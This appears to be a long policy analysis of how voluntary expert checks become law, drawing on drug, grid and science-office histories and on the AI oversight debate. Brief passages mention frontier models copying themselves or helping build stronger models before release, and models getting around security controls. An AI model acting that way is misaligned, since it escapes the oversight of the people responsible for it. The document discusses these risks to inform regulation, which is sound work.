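In 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, and companies have faced penalties for violations since then. By 2025 FERC could fine a company almost $1.6 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout in which an engineer had disabled a layer of protective equipment without telling the control center.

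FERC set up an Office of Electric Reliability, issued its own regulations and approved the first standards within about eighteen months of the Act. It could move that fast because NERC had already done nearly forty years of technical work. Here a voluntary scheme did provide the base for later regulation, but its expertise belonged to the industry, so the government still had to build a staff able to judge it.

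Trees have caused no cascading blackout since the standards became mandatory. The worst tree-related outage, in 2007, affected about 40,000 customers. But the 2008 blackout in Florida and the 2011 blackout in the Southwest, like the one in 2003, happened partly because operators did not know enough about the state of their systems. First and Faugust, FERC lawyers who might be expected to give the standards full credit, concede that luck may explain some of the improvement.

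### What helped the schemes become law

Four conditions could plausibly help turn a voluntary scheme into law, and the two cases did not share all of them.

| | British drug review | North American grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed technical standard | Established ways to judge animal and patient studies | Common criteria developed since 1968 |
| Participation | Companies agreed to submit all new drugs | Utilities across the country |
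| Visible failure of the voluntary scheme | None | The 2003 blackout |
| Industry support for one binding rule | Acceptance, though companies had preferred to avoid a law | A broad coalition from 1999 |
| Time from start of scheme to law | 4 years 10 months | 37 years 2 months |
| Time from start of scheme to enforcement | 7 years 8 months | About 39 years |

The British scheme became law without failing first. Thalidomide had exposed the danger of having no checks, and the government treated the Committee as a temporary measure while it prepared a bill. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills. In the United States, the other three conditions were in place by 1999, but Congress did not act until after a disaster.

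The thirty-seven years also overstate how long the American campaign took, because for most of that time the industry was not asking for binding rules. Congress acted less than eight years after NERC's panel recommended them in December 1997.

Industry support probably mattered most for the content of the American law. A mandatory standard would add few costs for a utility that already trimmed its trees, and would make its less careful neighbors catch up. AI developers that already submit models for testing could support a law for the same reason. They would find it harder to agree on a text, because there is no accepted measure of a frontier model's safety comparable to the distance between a branch and a power line.

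### The schemes that never became law

These two cases are well known partly because they ended in legislation, so they can't show how often voluntary checks become law. NERC's history does offer a partial comparison. In 1990 its scheme would have counted as one that stayed voluntary, since it had gone 22 years without becoming law, despite the famous 1977 blackout. By 2003 the industry had a draft law that most of its branches supported, which it did not have in 1977. Similarly, the FDA's reform bill was already before Congress when Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people. But the 2003 blackout was also far larger than the 1977 one, which was confined to New York City, so the draft may not explain the whole difference in outcome.

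### Weak standards made binding

Critics may also worry that the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme will carry over into the law that replaces it. When an industry has helped write the standards or agreed to them, legislators may simply require what companies were already willing to do. Both cases give some support to this worry.

In Britain, the Act was strict about new drugs but gave every medicine already on sale a "license of right" without further scrutiny. These licenses covered thousands of products, including the hormone pregnancy test Primodos, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. The government began a systematic review of old drugs only in 1975, in response to a European directive, and took until 1990 to finish it. Officials could review a drug urgently if it caused concern, but only after someone had noticed the harm.

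According to Hansard (1980), the British committees also judged new drugs mainly on evidence from the companies selling them, both before and after the Act. The AI testing institutes have an advantage because their staff run their own tests. A law that relied on developers' reports instead of those tests would remove that advantage.

The first dispute on the American grid was over which power lines the standards should cover. NERC's definition generally included lines of 100 kilovolts and above. FERC wanted to add others, including lines that carry power to major centers of demand. Utilities protested that FERC's wording was vague, and municipalities warned that the change could burden hundreds of small organizations with little effect on the grid. In 2007 FERC gave way and kept NERC's definition "for at least an initial period".

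The standards then became less adequate as the grid changed, an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call drift. NERC had written them for a system that ran mainly on fossil fuels. Solar and wind farms connect through inverters, electronic devices that can shut down together after a single fault, as at least a dozen NERC reports documented. Many of these farms were too small for the standards to cover individually, though losing many at once could threaten the whole system. In 2022 FERC told NERC to bring more of them under the rules, and in 2024 FERC approved NERC's new size limits. The number of registered companies and other organizations rose from at most about 1,400 to more than 1,800.

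The industry's first standards were therefore not final. According to First and Faugust, FERC has often used its power to order new standards, and this has mattered more than the statute's text might suggest. A legislature that adopts an industry's standards should give the regulator at least this power and enough specialists to recognize inadequate standards. Even then, change may be slow. FERC can set a deadline, but it has to give NERC enough time to consult the industry, and if the new draft is too weak, FERC can only send it back again.

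## Expert offices that were closed, narrowed or put under pressure

In 1995 the US Congress closed the office that advised it on technology and nearly closed an agency that studied which medical treatments work. In 1953 a commerce secretary forced out the head of the government's measurement laboratory after the laboratory's tests showed that a battery additive was useless. All three offices had skilled staff, which supporters expect a small AI office to build first. The quality of their work explains little of why they fared so differently.

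### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they had to take technical advice from executive agencies, often about programs those agencies wanted to run. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a design that made it hard for the office to take sides. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board and chose its director. The office worked mainly on subjects that committee chairs requested, and it set out options without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports and shorter papers in all.

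Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Most accounts from 1995 give a staff of between 190 and 200. Counts vary because Congress capped permanent employees at 143 and later figures seem to include contractors.

Even some of the office's supporters thought it was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, by which time Congress might already have voted. The angriest dispute was over a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in 1984 that OTA's quality control was as careful as its sister agencies', but accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the program. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress as a Democrat, later replied that the analysts had simply concluded that the technology would not work as claimed.

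By 1995 critics were mainly arguing that OTA duplicated other offices. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, admitted that it had "done a good job" but thought the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the National Academies could do the same work. His party had just won both chambers after promising to cut congressional staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget, AIP (1995) reported. OTA accounted for less than 1 percent of that budget, but closing it would provide 11 percent of the savings.

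The office had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York, proposed moving its work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million and about 140 of its 190 jobs. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House adopted his amendment, as does a Senate committee quoted by the Congressional Research Service, although the research service itself writes at one point that the amendment failed. The Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service. Senator Ernest Hollings then tried to save OTA as a separate office and lost by 54 votes to 45. The final bill funded only its shutdown, and OTA closed at the end of September.

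The Office of Technology Assessment was easy to cut. The public had barely heard of it, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The Democratic chairs who had requested much of its work lost their posts in January 1995. Closing it also did not stop payments to voters or delay companies' permits, so members who voted for closure had little reason to expect complaints at home.

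Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could bring OTA back by appropriating money and appointing a new board and advisory council. It has not done so in more than thirty years. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million for the office, but the final spending act left the money out. A panel that studied Congress's need for scientific advice that year did not evaluate reviving OTA. One of its members, Michael McCord, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to do so.

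GAO, Congress's auditing agency, later took up some of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to try a single technology assessment for up to $500,000, and the resulting report on biometrics at the border appeared in November 2002. GAO had published 16 assessments by April 2020, fewer than one a year. OTA's total of 750 includes many short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but OTA still produced far more. In 2019 GAO opened a dedicated science and technology office with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. Congress therefore got its first substitute report seven years after OTA closed, and an office that might eventually approach OTA's size after 24. Packard was right that another agency could do this work, but none was ready to take it over in 1995.

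### The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) had much more specific opponents. Congress created it in 1989 to find out which treatments help patients, and there was little opposition at the time, according to *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003). Jaggar (1995), in *Practice Guidelines*, called it the government's "focal point" for such research. The agency also sponsored guidelines, in which panels of experts reviewed the evidence on a condition and advised doctors how to treat it.

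In the mid-1990s one of these panels advised surgeons not to treat acute back pain with spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, because there was little evidence that it worked for many patients. Meier reports in *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield* that spine specialists called the report flawed, and that a medical device maker sued to block its release and lost. An association of back surgeons also campaigned to end the agency's funding, according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

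Richard Deyo, a member of the panel, blamed the North American Spine Society for adding to the anger. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, he said many of the society's members practiced a particularly aggressive form of surgery. Deyo was defending his own work, though he conceded that the guideline was already out of date.

The surgeons had good reason to organize, because a surgeon who performs fewer fusions knows how much income the guideline has cost. Patients who avoid a useless operation may never learn that the agency played a part. Insurers and taxpayers also gain, but the saving on any one operation is a tiny part of what they spend.

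In 1995 the House voted to eliminate the agency's funding, and its opponents joked that the initials stood for "Agency for High Cost Publications and Research". The surgeons were partly responsible, but the word "policy" in the agency's name also reminded Republicans of President Clinton's failed health care plan. A handful of Republican senators rescued the agency, but its budget was still cut. According to Washington Monthly, it lost 21 percent of its $159 million budget, which would have left about $126 million. Other accounts, including one from the agency's spokeswoman, say that Congress cut the budget in half. The 21 percent figure is probably more reliable because it comes with a starting amount, and the larger one may describe only part of the agency's money.

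In April 1996 the agency's administrator, Clifton Gaus, announced that it would stop developing guidelines, as Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* reported. He had worked with moderate Republican senators to narrow the agency's mission to collecting and sharing data. The agency could no longer give Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, explicit guidance on which treatments to cover.

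The agency then quickly regained political support. In 1999 Congress reauthorized it with overwhelming support as the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Managed Care (1999) reported that the bill would provide $250 million for fiscal year 2000, about twice what was left after the cut, and would steer the agency away from anything resembling policymaking. The agency fully recovered its budget, but it had given up its most direct influence on what doctors did.

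The agency's separate existence came into question again in March 2025, when the Department of Health and Human Services announced a reorganization that would merge it with the department's planning and evaluation office to form a new Office of Strategy. Congress had set out the agency's name and duties in statute, but the department announced the merger without new legislation.

### Battery AD-X2

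The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, got into trouble over AD-X2, a battery additive made of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt. Its seller, Jess Ritchie, claimed it could revive apparently dead car batteries. The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, an official history.

Ritchie nevertheless had many satisfied customers. When a discharged battery stands unused, hard crystals grow on its plates and it delivers little current. Charging it slowly, with some discharging in between, can often restore it without any additive. Ritchie's instructions told customers to do this, so a customer who followed them might see a real improvement and credit the powder. A tester could separate the effect of the powder, AD-X2, from the effect of the charging only by giving similar batteries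 the same treatment with and without it.

In 1952 the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, tried to settle the argument with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The staff numbered the batteries and treated half at random, and only Astin knew which half. Ritchie was allowed an observer. A panel that included Ritchie's representatives examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau reported no benefit. Ritchie rejected the result, partly because the staff had changed his rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought they had agreed on the change, but nobody had put it in writing.

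Staff of the Senate's small business committee then asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for separate tests. In December the committee published the results alongside comments from Ritchie's consultant, who claimed that the results completely supported the product. MIT did not judge in its report whether AD-X2 was worth buying. It had run its tests with acid so dilute that it occurs only in nearly flat batteries. The Bureau could reproduce just one of the eight reported effects, a change in the size of the gas bubbles.

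By then Ritchie had considerable political support. His distributors had persuaded 28 senators to write to the Bureau in the second half of 1951, and when Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in 1953, they wrote to him too. Weeks's department stopped the Bureau from sending out information on battery additives and then demanded Astin's resignation. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated two days before Astin was due to leave, carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it to the public. In 2026 the US testing center, which is part of the same agency, lost a director and control over its publications in much the same way.

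Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". This was a poor reason to reject a controlled test. He argued more persuasively that the Bureau's findings could lead other agencies to act against a small company that had no means of fighting the government. The Post Office had relied on the Bureau's tests when it issued a fraud order stopping Ritchie's mail, though it suspended the order after three days at Weeks's request.

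On April 3 employees found carnations at the Bureau's gates with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. Martin recounts in *Acid Test* that dozens of scientific organizations condemned Astin's firing. As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to quit. The risk of losing staff was greatest in the divisions that developed weapons, whose head warned that departures would set back the country's guided missile program.

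Weeks also needed outside scientists. He wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him temporarily. That August, Weeks reinstated him permanently.

The Academy's committee reported in October that the Bureau's battery testing was excellent and that the evidence supported the Bureau's conclusion that AD-X2 was "without merit". A second committee, with members nominated by scientific and engineering societies, called for more basic research and for moving weapons work to the Defense Department. It also recommended that the commerce secretary share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products, to protect the Bureau from political pressure. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks later became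 one of the Bureau's strongest supporters.

But the Bureau's victory did not remove AD-X2 from the market. The Post Office canceled its fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie in 1956. NIST concludes that both Ritchie and the Bureau came out stronger. The Bureau seems never to have resumed distributing its circular on additives, and it eventually stopped testing commercial products. Meanwhile, its staff had added AD-X2 to three cells in the laboratory's own power supply and left three others untreated. After ten and a half years, the treated cells averaged 3.5 percent of the untreated cells' capacity, though six cells are too few to support a firm conclusion.

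### Who objected and who needed the office

| | OTA | AHCPR | Bureau of Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected to its findings | Supporters of missile defense, and members who saw a liberal bias | Back surgeons and a device maker | One company and its distributors |
| Who needed its work | Committee chairs | Researchers, doctors and Medicare | The military, industry, scientists and regulators |
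| Public attention | Little | Little before the back-pain dispute | Front-page news after the firing |
| Who controlled its money | Congress, from its own budget | Congress, from the health budget | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| Outcome | Closed | Smaller budget, no more guidelines | Director reinstated, product testing later abandoned |

An office could lose its director, or be closed, without a powerful opponent. Ritchie's company was tiny, but he got a director fired. OTA's findings cost no industry as much as the back-pain guideline threatened to cost surgeons, yet OTA was the only one of the three offices that closed. Its main problem in 1995 was that too few people needed it, and its main users could vote to close it.

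The Bureau's other work was much harder to do without. Its tests for regulatory agencies cost about $25,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of its budget, while other staff designed missiles and maintained the measurements that industry relied on. Weeks could not punish the Bureau for its battery tests without putting that work at risk. An AI office that only tests models for severe risks would not have this protection, which is a good reason to have it do routine work for other agencies too. But such work can also change an office in unwelcome ways. The second review partly blamed the weapons programs for crowding out basic research, and about 2,000 people left the Bureau when the government moved those programs elsewhere.

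Both surviving offices stopped doing the work that had caused the dispute. Lewis's count of closures would not include this kind of loss, which is the most likely political consequence of an unwelcome finding. Officials may also avoid such findings in advance by choosing subjects that will not anger anyone, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### Statute, neutrality and allies

All three offices were established by statute, but that did not protect them from attack. Congress stopped funding OTA but left the law that created it unchanged. AHCPR continued to exist in law but lost its most important program. The Bureau's director was a civil servant, but the president could remove him at will.

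One part of the Bureau's statute did help Astin. It provided for a Visiting Committee of distinguished outside scientists, who reviewed the Bureau every year and reported to the commerce secretary. Bronk was a member, so the scientists already had a formal reason to meet Weeks when they wanted to challenge the firing. The committee later unanimously urged Weeks to keep Astin. Legislators could easily include a similar committee in a law for an AI testing office, and it would probably be more useful than another clause describing the office's duties.

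Neutrality also gave these offices little protection. OTA had a balanced board and recommended no policies, but its critics still saw partisanship in its technical judgments. The lack of recommendations may even have made it easier to close, because a member of Congress who won an argument with the help of an OTA report could not point to an OTA recommendation. The Bureau avoided naming brands in its own publications. But when Ritchie claimed that its general warnings did not cover AD-X2, the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned for honest advertising, publish a statement naming his product.

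Outside allies made the biggest difference, mostly because they could withhold help that officials needed. Weeks needed Bronk's help with the review, and the government needed the missile engineers. OTA had supporters in Congress, but too few votes to save it. AHCPR's few Republican allies in the Senate had enough influence to save it, but the agency had to give up some of its work to keep their support. AI testers can also threaten to quit, but this will work only if the government wants to keep them.

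Outside review helped Astin because the dispute had a fairly clear technical answer and the reviewers were independent of him. OTA's director also sought outside opinions on its missile-defense study, from three analysts he chose himself. They praised the study and told him not to withdraw it, but the Heritage Foundation dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defense. An AI office whose findings cost a developer money will need reviewers whom its critics have already agreed to trust. Those reviewers may still disagree, because it is much harder to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release than whether a powder improves a battery.

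## The dispute among advocates: build institutions first or win rules first

Advocates of stronger AI oversight disagree about what to ask governments for first. Some want staff, tests and information before detailed rules, because officials who don't understand frontier models will regulate them badly. Others want binding limits on developers now, because an office without powers can't stop the release of a model it finds dangerous. Most people on both sides want a capable office in the end, but they disagree about when it should get legal power, how much, and what advocates should give up in exchange.

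### The case for building institutions first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest version of this case for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules will suit it.
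3. Governments will have to oversee any technology with such serious military uses.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it well takes years.

Some advocates of building institutions first conclude that governments should avoid overregulating now and spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that preparation costs taxpayers money but barely slows innovation, so they would accept even a program with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing.

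Their program includes some rules, such as reporting duties, whistleblower protections and eventually audits. It also calls for better security at AI companies and more expert staff than current laws require. They describe the reporting rule that BIS proposed under Biden as about five companies each sending an email every few months. BIS expected the rule to take more work than that, but the duty was still light. For now, they oppose a system in which companies need approval to develop a model.

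One reason is that early rules can be wrong and hard to change. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best models of its time. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which requires staff who can tell when a definition is out of date.

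Other organizations reach similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors for the government's cyber tests and wants the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early to be published, but it would leave participation voluntary. Watney, a co-founder of the innovation policy think tank Institute for Progress, quotes *Radical Optionality* with approval in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He favors policies that would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

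Supporters also think this program can pass. Winter and Bullock observe that almost nobody publicly opposes more investment in testing and that leading developers support it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented their approach in *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for H.R. 9363 also fits the claim that the program can pass.

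But the support may be broad because it requires so little of the supporters, and it has not yet produced much capacity. Congress still gives the US center $10 million a year. Sources told Transformer that a House budget rule stopped members from authorizing more than $20 million in H.R. 9363.

### The case for winning rules first

In March 2025 the campaign group ControlAI warned the White House that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can might be only two to four years away. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) asked Congress to turn the US institute into an independent regulator led by a bipartisan panel of commissioners. Companies would need a license to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, to run a large computing cluster, or to build applications on a licensed model. The regulator could order a dangerous model shut down, and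 the law would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes much the same for the British institute.

This plan would need far more staff than either institute has. Computing clusters would need a license if they could perform at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order and roughly what a hundred high-end AI chips can do. The regulator would have to oversee many data centers as well as a few leading developers.

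PauseAI campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful AI, and its proposed treaty would also create an international agency to approve deployments and large training runs. PauseAI's *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* supports government testing as a way to tell when a model has crossed a red line. But it warns that blocking the model's release is not enough, because the model could copy itself or help build a more powerful one while still inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in makes this a serious objection to any system that checks models only before release.

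The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, its researcher Aaron Scher argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, so the world may need a treaty against building it. He adds that some plans to stay ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. A national testing office cannot address this global threat on its own, though a treaty would need experts to check that countries were complying.

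Many critics of the June 2026 House draft objected instead to what they would have to give up. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, accepted that the center should write rules for audits. The signatories objected to a ban on state laws in exchange, especially as the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe". Brad Carson, who had welcomed the center's focus on testing in 2025, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor under state protections into a federal ceiling.

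The letter also makes a technical argument about preemption. The draft let states regulate how companies deployed AI but not how they developed it. Developers usually use training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so companies could challenge almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about development. Even a weak challenge might deter a state attorney general with a small budget.

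Rules-first advocates also fear that a testing office will give false reassurance. Voters may take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government", and ministers can point to the office when someone asks for a law, as British ministers have done. But California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws while the federal center existed. An office can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing what it did not test and which of its warnings a developer ignored, if its superiors allow it.

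Building expertise first may also be a mistake. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but wanted more public support before acting. They argue that a movement can use a crisis only if it already exists when the crisis comes. Winter and Bullock reason the same way about civil servants. The two kinds of preparation are compatible, but they require a protest movement to organize voters and a separate testing office to evaluate models.

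Binding rules can also attract wide support, at least in principle. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that in sixteen months about three policy advisers persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding regulation, though it discloses a potential conflict of interest. Signing a statement is also much easier than voting for a law that might drive away investment.

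### OpenAI's plan to combine them

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed building the center's capacity and then making its tests compulsory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) announced the plan, and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines it clause by clause. It would work as follows:

1. Congress makes the center permanent and gives it money, flexible hiring powers and access to classified computers.
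2. Once the center is ready, developers must submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release.
3. The center recommends changes but cannot approve or block a release. The developer publishes the findings and its response.
4. If the center misses a deadline set by law, the developer can release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also wanted the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Unlike the White House, it preferred the center's civilian scientists to the National Security Agency as evaluators, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

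The plan would suit OpenAI commercially. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that compulsory reviews favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI already gives its models to the center, so the new duty would burden it less than a rival that had stayed out. The company would also escape three state laws, and the deadline would protect its release dates.

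Compulsory testing could still be a good idea. A voluntary system cannot reach companies that refuse, and any law that fixes this will hurt them more than companies that already cooperate. OpenAI's interest is a better reason to examine the clauses that limit the center's power than to reject testing. OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the center could help prevent harm before it occurs, but the center could not stop a release if the developer rejected its warning.

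Khan criticizes the deadline most sharply, because the duty would weaken as the center got busier. If five companies submitted models in the same month and the center could test only two in time, the other three could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

In September OpenAI asked for more. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that it wanted mandatory "gates" before deployment to test whether a model is aligned, meaning it reliably behaves as its developer intends. It also wanted companies to promptly report in writing when a model gets around security controls. The gates would be much stronger than the June plan if a model that failed the tests could not go on sale.

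Other plans are clearer about this and answer the fear of false reassurance better than OpenAI's June blueprint does. Khan notes that Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic could gain from strict testing for the same reasons as OpenAI, but a power to block would apply to its own models too.

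### Delay, political misuse and capture

Some people oppose building this capacity because they expect it to slow innovation. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that companies would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quotes both Castro and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who would accept reviews that took a few days or weeks. Fast reviews require enough staff, so keeping the office small is a poor way to prevent delay. The danger of delay is, however, a good reason to keep testing voluntary until the office grows.

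Audits and data-sharing could also expose companies' trade secrets, the trade group NetChoice warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Any reporting duty carries this risk, and reducing it takes secure computers and trained staff.

Political misuse is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their program partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In their view, the government seemed to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They think skill at testing models is much harder to abuse than emergency powers. The June export controls partly support them, since officials took Anthropic's models off the market with little influence from the center, and keeping the center weak did not protect the company.

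An administration could still use a testing office to hurt a company it disliked, for instance by publishing only the damaging results. Carvao recommends that Congress define which models and risks the tests cover, set time limits and require public reporting, and he warns against reviews without appeal rights. These safeguards all need legislation, so people who fear misuse have a reason to want some rules early.

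Other critics worry that the developers will control the office. Under OpenAI's plan, the center would work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It would rely partly on the companies' own measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure also decides what counts as dangerous. The center would have to recruit from the same companies, but the plan has no rules on conflicts of interest or on how soon staff can return to a developer.

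Khan recommends published methods, independent checks and final control by the public office. Because there are only about five leading developers, the government could also do the assessments itself instead of creating a market of private auditors paid by the developers. The Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research centers, which do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

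Winning strong rules first would not remove this danger, because companies have more reason to influence a regulator that can refuse them a license. ControlAI's proposed regulator could also depend on fees from the companies it licensed. Those fees would have to be compulsory, as New York's are.

### Four premises

For a small testing office to become the base for effective regulation, four things have to be true:

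1. The office learns things that matter for regulation.
2. The knowledge survives changes of staff and government.
3. The knowledge leads to legal authority.
4. The authority arrives in time.

The first premise is well supported for dangers such as hacking. American and British testers have designed difficult tests and found weaknesses that companies later fixed. They have learned less about the dangers that worry ControlAI and MIRI most. Khan notes that there is still no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and testers see only what developers choose to show them.

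The evidence is mixed on whether an office's expertise lasts. The US center kept testing models through a change of president but has since lost experienced staff. Written methods and private tests can remain in use after the people who made them leave, but they need constant updating as models improve. A statute would do more to protect the office than to preserve its knowledge.

The third premise is the weakest. The US center's skilled staff had little influence over the June decisions, and the British institute, which has more money and influence, still has no statute. Bullock gave Transformer a more plausible account, in which long quiet periods end in short bursts of legislation after something frightening happens. Expertise would help determine what a law contains, and the crisis would determine when it passes. The histories of the FDA and the American grid fit this account better.

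Even so, skill does not guarantee that the office will get the new powers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model led Representative Trahan to support the June House draft, which gave the center a large role. The July bill assigned the work to a new official instead. Bullock thinks a federal framework could be worth having even under an unenthusiastic commerce secretary, because later officials would inherit its powers. But he judged that the harm from the June draft's broad preemption would outweigh the good in the rest of the draft.

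The fourth premise depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. ControlAI's estimate implies a date between March 2027 and March 2029, while Bullock thinks AI with extremely serious security implications could arrive within ten years and possibly within two. The British drug scheme, one of the faster precedents, took almost five years to become law and almost eight to reach enforcement. At that pace, an American testing office founded in November 2023 would get a law in September 2028 and start enforcing it in July 2031. Enforcement would come too late if ControlAI is right, but in time if the technology takes the full ten years.

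Short timelines are also a problem for the rules-first camp. A treaty between rival powers could easily take longer than a domestic law, and da Rui and Fournes themselves include a technical framework "ready to execute" among the conditions for a pause. If a government had to write an emergency law in a few weeks, it would need people who already understood the models. The timing argument therefore supports asking for legal powers now, but not postponing hiring.

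All four premises have to hold, so moderate doubts about each can make success unlikely. Someone who gave them probabilities of 90, 70, 40 and 50 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones held, would put the chance of the whole process succeeding at about 13 percent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5). Winter and Bullock could reply that, with stakes this high, a 13 percent chance easily justifies the cost. The office would also do some good even if the process failed, because developers would still fix weaknesses that its staff found. But a 13 percent chance is too low for advocates to rely on the office alone.

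### Choosing between money and a weak reporting duty

An advocacy group with enough staff for only one campaign in Congress in 2027 could ask for another $10 million for the US center, which would double the annual appropriation. Or it could ask for a weak reporting duty, requiring frontier developers to send the center a quarterly summary of risks from their internal models. The duty would carry small fines and no right to inspect anything.

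The group cares about how much its own campaign would change the odds. It counts a year of extra funding as one unit of benefit, and a year of reports as only half a unit because California and New York will already be receiving similar summaries. The numbers are invented to show how the decision works.

| | Extra funding | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing without the campaign | 50% | 15% |
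| Chance of passing with the campaign | 60% | 20% |
| How long it would probably last | 1 year | 5 years |
| Benefit per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain from the campaign | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The group narrowly chooses the reporting duty. The duty is less likely to pass than the funding, but Congress would not have to renew it every year. The group would choose funding instead if a year of reports were worth less than 0.4 units. The reports could be worth that little if the center had nobody free to read them, if the law forbade regulators to use them, or if the bill also displaced the state reporting duties, since the federal reports would then mostly replace information that governments already had.

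The group might also choose funding if it expected a crisis within a year, because the duty might barely have started by then, while new money could already be paying for tests. It would prefer funding, too, if the same effort could win $90 million instead of $10 million.

The case for reporting would also be stronger if developers stopped sharing information voluntarily, because the reporting duty might then be the center's only regular source on their internal models. Extra money would be worth less if the center could not hire good people or if the White House kept the center's findings from Congress. If the reporting bill's sponsors would accept an amendment to pay for a few analysts, the group should ask for that before choosing between the money and the reporting duty.
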